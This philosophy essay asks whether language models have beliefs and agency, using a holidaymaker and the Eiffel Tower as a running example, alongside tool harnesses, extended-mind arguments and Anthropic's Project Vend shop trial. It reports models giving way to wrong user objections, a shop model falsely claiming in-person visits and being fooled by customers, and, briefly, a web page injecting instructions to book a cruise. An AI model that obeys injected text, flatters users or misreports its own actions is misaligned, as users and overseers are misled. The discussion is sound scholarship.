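Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, object to the idea that text contains language. They say that people who make large claims for language models assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. On their enactive view, language is an activity. People in a job interview, for example, manage tone, timing, silences and each other's expectations as well as choosing words, and each remark is incomplete until somebody responds to it. Birhane and McGann therefore set the requirements for linguistic agency that Chen and Chen tried to build into a program.

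Talking to a model has been compared to playing a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks. The player never reaches the edge, so the game's world seems as rich as the real one. But up close, a wall blurs, because there is no more detail to see. Similarly, a model can always produce more text, but it may produce nonsense when someone asks for finer detail. Two people who misunderstand each other can check the world they share, by pointing or by going to look, but a user and a model can only exchange more text.

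Suppose the holidaymaker writes that she is standing under the Eiffel Tower and there are slot machines everywhere. A friend beside her would see that this is the replica in Las Vegas. A model may well work that out too, and if it doesn't, she can tell it. So people can repair a conversation with a model, but only by putting what they see into words. What a model writes about the location of famous buildings is very reliable, so Birhane and McGann go too far when they say there is no reliable relation between the world and the way a model generates text. Their stronger point is that the person and the model can't check that relation by looking at the same thing, as Davidson's mother and child can look at the same dog.

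### Does a model find out what its replies do?

Friston calls his account of how organisms perceive and act "active inference". Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models mostly fit this account. They argue that models act on the world because their replies have effects. For example, a holidaymaker reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and books a train there. But a deployed model mostly lacks a way to perceive those effects. As Kulveit told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, someone who moves his hand sees it move immediately. A model normally receives no information about whether the holidaymaker found the tower. She might describe her trip on a website, and developers might train the next model on that description, but at the time they trained a new model only about once a year.

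Kulveit and colleagues expected three developments to close the gap, each faster than the one before. Later models would train on web pages that earlier models had written, developers would fine-tune models on conversations with users, and eventually models would keep learning from every exchange. The first two have happened. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings was an example of the second, and it shows that a model may learn from whether its answer pleased the user rather than from whether she arrived safely.

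Developers can also train a model on what happens later in a conversation. In 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues published a method called CollabLLM, which continues a conversation with a simulated user and rewards a reply according to how well the conversation turns out. A clarifying question such as "Do you mean the one in Las Vegas?" can then earn a higher reward than an immediate answer. This gives the model's training some of the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues found missing, although the feedback comes from a program rather than a person.

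Many chatbots now also save notes on past conversations and add them to later prompts. If the holidaymaker reports that a strike had closed the tower, the model can use this information for the rest of the conversation, and perhaps when she returns next month. But its parameters usually don't change, so it will still direct the next visitor to the closed tower.

The original claim therefore needs narrowing. A deployed model can respond to the effects of its replies when a user reports them, but it usually can't learn from them in any lasting way or check what the user says. Bickhard thinks a system can represent things only if it can detect its own errors. A user's objection, such as "You're wrong, it's in Lyon", is a sign of error that a model can respond to. But the models in Fanous and colleagues' study often gave way whether the objection was right or wrong, so their responses were at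 best a poor way of detecting error.

### Social agents and quasi-beliefs

A chatbot that isn't an agent in the enactive sense may still be one in a weaker sense. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) favor studying separate aspects of agency, each of which comes in degrees, and reject the search for a single threshold between agents and everything else. They argue that some AI systems are social agents because they respond to social norms and intervene in social life. One example is a "virtual girlfriend" based on the influencer Caryn Marjorie, which had about a thousand customers in May 2023, each paying a dollar a minute.

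Having social effects can't be enough to make a system an agent, since a slot machine also changes people's lives. Responding to norms is a better criterion. A chatbot that stops joking when a user mentions a funeral does something no slot machine does. Whether this makes it an agent or only a very good imitation of one may be partly a dispute about the word "agent", but Symons and Abumusab are right that the effects on users deserve attention either way.

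Henry Shevlin has suggested that we might think of chatbots as minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires of a limited kind but little else that people have. Chalmers, more cautiously, says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as having the corresponding belief. He leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are ever real beliefs. By this standard, a chatbot almost certainly has a quasi-belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

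The term "quasi-belief" is useful because it lets people who disagree about machine minds describe the same behaviour. Having a quasi-belief requires little, though, since Block's lookup table would have them too. We also still have to say what has the quasi-beliefs, because the same parameters may serve thousands of conversations at once. In one, the model tells the holidaymaker that the tower is in Paris, and in another it writes a story for a child who wants the tower to be in Rome. If we treated all this text as the work of a single speaker, that speaker would constantly contradict itself, so it is probably better to attribute quasi-beliefs to the chatbot in a particular conversation.

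### Testing for belief across contexts

Goldstein and Levinstein think that before we attribute more than quasi-belief to a model, we need to know whether it has stable dispositions to act as well as inner representations. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. Friedman and Duede propose "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis", which combines tests of a system's behaviour across many different contexts with probes and similar tools.

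Their main reason is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not you believe it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent when she is in court but not when she talks to her husband. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can change with the practical stakes. Both guide behaviour and fit together with other states, so a probe might have found either one. To tell them apart, we have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see how the state responds.

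The table applies this idea to the chatbot's reply. It adds a third possibility, that the replies follow whatever the user seems to want.

| Change in the situation | If the chatbot believes it | If it only accepts it for some purpose | If it follows the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question comes up in a quiz, a travel plan and a history essay | "Paris" each time, and the travel plan goes there | "Paris" where the purpose requires it | "Paris", unless the user seems to want something else |
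| The user insists on Lyon but gives no evidence | Still "Paris" | Still "Paris", unless the purpose has changed | "Lyon" |
| Several reliable reports say that the tower has moved to Lyon | "Lyon", and directions and train times change too | "Lyon" only where the purpose requires accuracy | Depends on which answer the user prefers |
| The user wants a story set under the tower in Rome | "Rome" in the story, "Paris" if she asks where it really is | "Rome" for as long as the story is what matters | "Rome", then whatever she hopes to hear |
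| A mistake would now be expensive | The same answer, perhaps with advice to check | May change although the evidence hasn't | May become whatever reassures her |

No single row would be decisive. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard everyone else in the room give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line went along with it roughly a third of the time, and many said later that they had known better. A chatbot that agrees the tower is in Lyon might also be giving in while some inner state still favours Paris. We can ask people in private what they think. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to give it a task in which the tower's location matters but the user's opinion doesn't, such as checking a stranger's itinerary, and to use a probe to see whether the inner state changed along with the reply.

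If the itinerary, the directions and the probe all still placed the tower in Paris, and then all changed after good evidence that it had moved, this would be strong evidence of belief in Dennett's sense. It would also meet most of Shea's requirements. It wouldn't persuade enactivists, because their objection isn't about how consistently a chatbot replies.

Evidence against belief is harder to interpret, because people are inconsistent too. On some views, a person's beliefs are divided into fragments, and different situations activate different ones. Someone might write her old address on a form even though she would never drive there by mistake. A chatbot that told tourists the tower is in Paris and told engineers it is in Lyon might have fragmented beliefs, if each answer guided the rest of what it did in that context. But there would be little reason to say that the chatbot had any belief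 about where the tower is if its answer depended on trivial features of the wording, such as the position of a comma. Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse.

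## Language models with tools and memory

If a strike closes the Eiffel Tower, a chatbot without tools can get this information only if somebody mentions it. A model in a harness that gives it tools can look up the closure, change its plan and check that the change worked. This meets several requirements of relational accounts that conversation alone does not, but it also makes it harder to say which system meets them.

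### Buying a ticket

Suppose the holidaymaker asks an assistant to buy her a ticket for the tower on Tuesday. The harness gives the model her request, along with a description of each tool and the format for calling it. The model outputs only text, such as a request in that format to search for Tuesday's opening hours. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and gives the model the result, a report that a strike will close the tower that day.

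The network runs again on the longer text and outputs a call to the booking site for ten o'clock on Wednesday. The site replies that ten o'clock is full. The harness adds this reply to the text, the model tries eleven, and the site returns a confirmation number. The model then outputs a command to save a note about the strike and the booking, and then a message to the holidaymaker. The cycle ends when the model answers without making another call or reaches a limit the developer set.

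The parameters haven't changed, and the model received only text. But some of that text depended on what the model had just done, and some on how things were in Paris that week.

### What the tools and notes contribute

The search causally connects the model to a current fact. Nobody knew about the strike when the developer trained the model, and if the unions had called it off, the search result and the ticket would have been different. On theories like Shea's, inner states must vary with what they represent, and a state can vary with Tuesday's closure only if news of the closure reaches the network. A search result is still testimony, and the page may be out of date. The booking site is more reliable, because its own records determine whether eleven o'clock is free.

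The refusal at ten o'clock is an error that the system can register, as Bickhard requires. The call was refused when it should have been confirmed, and that mismatch changed what the model did next. But tools report only the failures they were designed to report. If the model mistakenly books the viewing deck of the replica in Las Vegas, it still gets a confirmation number, with no sign of the error.

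Kulveit and colleagues thought that deployed models mostly couldn't perceive the effects of their outputs. But a model with access to the holidaymaker's bookings can check that the new booking is there. *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (Clark, 2024) compares systems like ChatGPT with the human brain. Clark argues that brains also predict constantly, but their predictions guide action, and the results correct the predictions. The tool cycle gives a model a slow and patchy version of this loop.

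The saved note matters most for theories that base content on history. Voyager, a 2023 system, uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*, whenever Voyager succeeds in making a new item, it adds the instructions that worked to a library, and later plans can use them as single steps. Past success then explains why an instruction is in the library, which is close to what Millikan requires of a proper function. So a system like this can acquire functions after training, while its parameters stay fixed. The case for attributing a function is weaker for a note that the harness saves whether or not it helps.

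Notes also change what the model has to do. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare them to a shopping list, which lets a shopper recognise what she needs instead of recalling it, but doesn't improve her memory. In their example, a model adding a feature to a large program without help must keep the program's structure, the team's conventions and its own progress in one fragile prompt. Stored notes, written procedures and fixed formats for tools take over much of this work. Zhou and colleagues conclude that where to draw the line between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance, and they leave open whether the notes are part of a mind.

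### Otto's notebook

The argument that notes can be part of a mind was originally about people. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) imagines two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook of useful information, so he looks up the address in it and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

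Clark and Chalmers rely on a parity principle, on which something outside the head is part of a cognitive process if it does a job that we would count as cognitive inside the head. They also stress that Otto nearly always has his notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. These conditions are meant to avoid counting every library as part of everyone's mind. Putnam's Twin Earth case is supposed to show that the environment helps to determine what a mental state is about. The Otto case is supposed to support a different kind of externalism, on which the state itself can be partly in the environment.

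Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being coupled to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A mathematician's pencil interacts closely with her thinking, but the pencil doesn't think. They propose that cognitive processes must involve original content, and the ink in Otto's notebook has only the content that people's conventions give it.

Clark can agree that the notebook doesn't think. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. The parity principle requires the notebook to play the right role, not just to be coupled to Otto. The first premise in Gertler's critical reconstruction of the argument is that Otto's records play the same role as ordinary beliefs in explaining his behaviour and his conscious states. This is true if we describe the role broadly enough, but false if we include the details that psychologists study, such as people's tendency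 to remember words better when they came up with them themselves. So the case for counting Otto's records as beliefs depends on which of those details matter to having a belief, and the example doesn't show which do.

Adams and Aizawa's requirement is also harder for a language model to meet than for Otto. Otto's brain has original content, and the only dispute is about his notebook. If a language model has no original content, as Fodor would say, it has no mind for its notes to extend.

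### Which system has the belief?

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a system that resembles Otto. They divided 58 of Andy Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs and stored each one with a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, an app converts it into numbers in the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs and adds them to a prompt for GPT-3.5. The system, called "Digital Andy", answers questions about Clark's philosophy without any further training of GPT-3.5.

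GPT-3.5 could answer many of the questions fairly well without the paragraphs, so its parameters already contained some of the information. Smart and colleagues don't think this matters. If Inga chose to look up the museum's address in a notebook, the notebook would guide her on that occasion even though she could have remembered the address. But the model must use the paragraphs, and there is some evidence that it did. When asked about the "dark room problem" (why a creature that tries to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in the dark), the model failed to connect it with Clark's work on prediction without the paragraphs.

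Smart, the lead author, still concludes that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though not all three authors agree. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas Digital Andy receives paragraphs that the app has fetched. All the processing begins and ends with the app, so we could equally call the model the app's tool. Newer models that initiate searches themselves would avoid this problem.

Who starts the search is a doubtful test, because a smell can bring back a memory that Inga wasn't trying to recall, and the memory is still hers. Newer models don't avoid the problem completely, because even when the model starts the search, the harness runs the network at each step and carries out the calls.

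Engineers usually settle the boundary between a system and its environment by convention. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) places tools in the model's environment, and calls the model's input perception and its output action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place memory files inside the agent. Their main example is a simulated town from 2023 in which each character has a file of observations and goals. One character's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the character invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the sentences in the file are the character's beliefs and desires. The sentences have meanings and cause behaviour, which is most of what Fodor required of beliefs, so the character's language of thought is English.

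This is a convenient way to find beliefs that anyone can read, but a sentence in a file has no effect unless the model uses it. If a file contains "The tower is closed on Tuesday" and the model books a visit for Tuesday anyway, it would be odd to say the system believes the tower is closed that day. The belief, if there is one, depends on both the file and how the model uses it.

It helps to ask about each ability separately. The table does this for the holidaymaker's ticket.

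| Ability | Parameters alone | Model with its harness | Both, with the holidaymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having information about the strike | No, since it came after training | Yes, from the search and then the note | Yes, once she reads the message |
| Registering a failed booking | No | Yes, if a tool reports the failure | Yes, even if the ticket is for the wrong tower |
| Having the trip as a goal | No | Only as her request describes it | Yes |
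| Continuing the task tomorrow | No record of today | Yes, while somebody keeps the service running | Yes |

In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott similarly distinguishes a bare model from software that contains one. If the software can search and take notes, results from either one may be weak evidence about the other.

### Scaffolds and octopus arms

In this debate, a scaffold is something in the environment that people use to help them think or act. A middle view treats tools as scaffolds that can transform what someone can do without becoming part of her mind. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that AI systems are unusual scaffolds.

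Figà-Talamanca compares them to an octopus's arms, which contain about three-fifths of its nervous system. When an arm brings food to the mouth, its own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. An arm responds to its surroundings, moves without instructions from the brain and adapts its movements to the task, so it should count as an agent by the criteria that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed for artificial agents in 2004. But if a severed arm picks up some food and curls, nothing makes the movement an act of fetching food rather than a twitch, because there is no longer an animal to feed. Figà-Talamanca concludes that only the whole octopus is an agent. It has what he calls functional unity, because it both generates goals and pursues them.

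In his view, current AI systems lack this unity, because their behaviour makes sense as action only when we include the people who use them. They are "responsive" scaffolds because they change what they do without new instructions, and "contested" ones because it can be unclear who did something and for whom. For example, a social media site's recommender finds posts for a user while collecting data about her for the company. A ticket assistant might favour tours whose sellers pay its provider.

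The comparison suits a single search, which makes sense only as part of planning the holidaymaker's trip, but it suits longer tasks less well. An employee who spends a week organising her boss's trip is still acting, even though her goal came from someone else. Figà-Talamanca's requirement that an agent generate its own goals needs to allow for cases like hers. He accepts that several AI systems working as a unit could be an agent together, though none would be an agent alone.

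The user may gain more from the tools than the model does. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature, and that remembering this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. For example, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that people made better and more original moves after programs had surpassed them. The players had no program to help them during those games, so at least some of the improvement had become their own skill.

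*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places midtended creation, such as writing an itinerary with a model's suggestions, between creating something by one's own intention and using an outside resource to extend one's thinking. The assistant's notes are also hard to classify. If the holidaymaker relies on them to remember where she is staying, they resemble Otto's notebook, and the mind they might extend is hers. But she may not know what the assistant has saved, and its provider could change it overnight, so the case for counting the notes as part of her mind is weaker than the case for Otto's notebook.

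### Scores that depend on the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. Suppose a model scores 60% in a standard harness, which is the same for every provider's models, and 95% in one that its developer built to choose which text from earlier steps the model receives.

Choosing which text to keep doesn't reveal how a game works, so the model would still have to learn this by playing. The harness would help it use what it had learned, but wouldn't explain the whole score. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, so a model that scored 60% in a standard harness would have to be much better than they were. We can't divide the 95% into a part due to the model and a part due to the harness, just as we can't say how much of a field's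 area is due to its length. We can say only how the score changes when one of them changes and the other stays the same.

Changing a language model's harness can change how many problems it solves. In *SWE-agent*, John Yang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real problems from software projects. It solved 11% of them with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for a language model. One of these commands edited files and rejected any edit that broke the rules of the programming language. When they removed this check and left everything else in place, the model solved 15%. So part of the improvement came from reporting errors that the model might otherwise have missed.

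We should compare models by their scores in the same standard harness, but to learn what a system can do in its actual niche, we need the score for the model and harness that people will use together. Both scores come from a game with fixed rules and a clear way to win, so neither is much evidence of what a system can do in messier surroundings.

### A model runs a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes the first month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could search the web, send emails, take notes, set prices and chat with customers. People from Andon Labs stocked the shop. Everyone called the model Claudius.

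Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A customer pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but resumed them within days. It also claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract, and promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

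Anthropic (December 2025) reports in *Project Vend: Phase two* that newer models and better tools almost eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. Claudius, the model running the shop, could now track customers and orders and see what each item had cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second model acting as chief executive helped less, because it approved generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Customers could still fool Claudius, and one convinced it that a vote had made him the chief executive.

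The trial is weak evidence about the harness alone, because Anthropic changed the models and the tools at about the same time. It is better evidence about which system is the shopkeeper. Anthropic kept the shop and the name when it replaced the model, which means Claudius continued with a new part if it was the whole system, but was replaced if it was the model. The discounts are also a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view. Claudius had stated its new policy in plain English, but the policy didn't control what it did later in the week, so it was hardly an intention.

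By the tests for agency discussed earlier, Claudius adapted to changes, though often only when customers pushed it to, and its goals were not very coherent.

### Does text get in the way?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that tools and memory don't turn a language model into a normal agent. The network keeps no record between calls, gives different outputs to the same prompt, and may respond very differently to a small change in wording. It also receives only text descriptions of things and doesn't sense the things themselves. Perrier and Bennett think these features make it hard even to identify an agent and recognise it later, whichever account of agency we choose.

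Nothing reaches a person's brain directly either. Light from a tree becomes electrical pulses in her nerves, and nobody concludes that she can't perceive the tree. So an intermediate code doesn't by itself prevent perception. How much the code leaves out matters, and so does whether the system can get more information. The holidaymaker's assistant can open another page or ask for a photograph. Many current models also process images directly, so the objection applies much less to them than to Digital Andy, which relied on a separate program to describe images in words.

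In programming, the text a model reads is often its environment, as when it edits a file. The objection is stronger in the shop, where someone could put a drink on the wrong shelf and Claudius would know only if a person or an instrument reported it.

Unlike light, text can also mislead a model by giving it instructions. A web page can tell the assistant to forget the Eiffel Tower and book a river cruise, and the model may treat this as a request from the user. Otto trusts his notebook partly because he wrote it himself. If a system trusted every page it read as much as Otto trusts his notebook, strangers could easily control it.

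Perrier and Bennett are right that a network on its own remembers nothing between calls. It can continue a task if it has notes, though they point out that this continuity depends on what someone chose to keep or summarise. But human memory is also selective, and a model can often write its own notes, so their claim that these systems struggle on every account of agency is too strong. It would be better to measure how well a particular model and harness keep to a goal, as they also recommend.

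### More mind, or a better-served tool?

The theories disagree about what a better harness adds. If attributing beliefs to the whole system helps us predict more of what it does, Dennett should say it has more beliefs. Shea's answer would depend on whether the system now does its task by using states that correspond to the world. Enactivists should see no difference in kind, because a system with notes and error messages still doesn't produce and maintain itself.

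Better fit to the environment is not enough to show that a system has more mental content. A safety rail makes a short-sighted person safer on the stairs without her perceiving anything new. Glasses improve almost everything she does, but they do so by giving her eyes a sharper image, which she can use to perceive more.

A harness can help a model by giving it information or by limiting what it can do. Suppose Claudius keeps selling drinks below cost. An engineer could show it what each drink cost, and it might then raise its prices. Or she could make the till block any price below cost, so that the model wouldn't need to track costs. Either change could stop the losses, but only the first would give the system a record of costs that it uses and that could be wrong. We could tell the two systems apart when some drinks were about to expire, because selling them below cost would then be better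 than throwing them away. A model that used the costs might lower the price, but the till would still block it.
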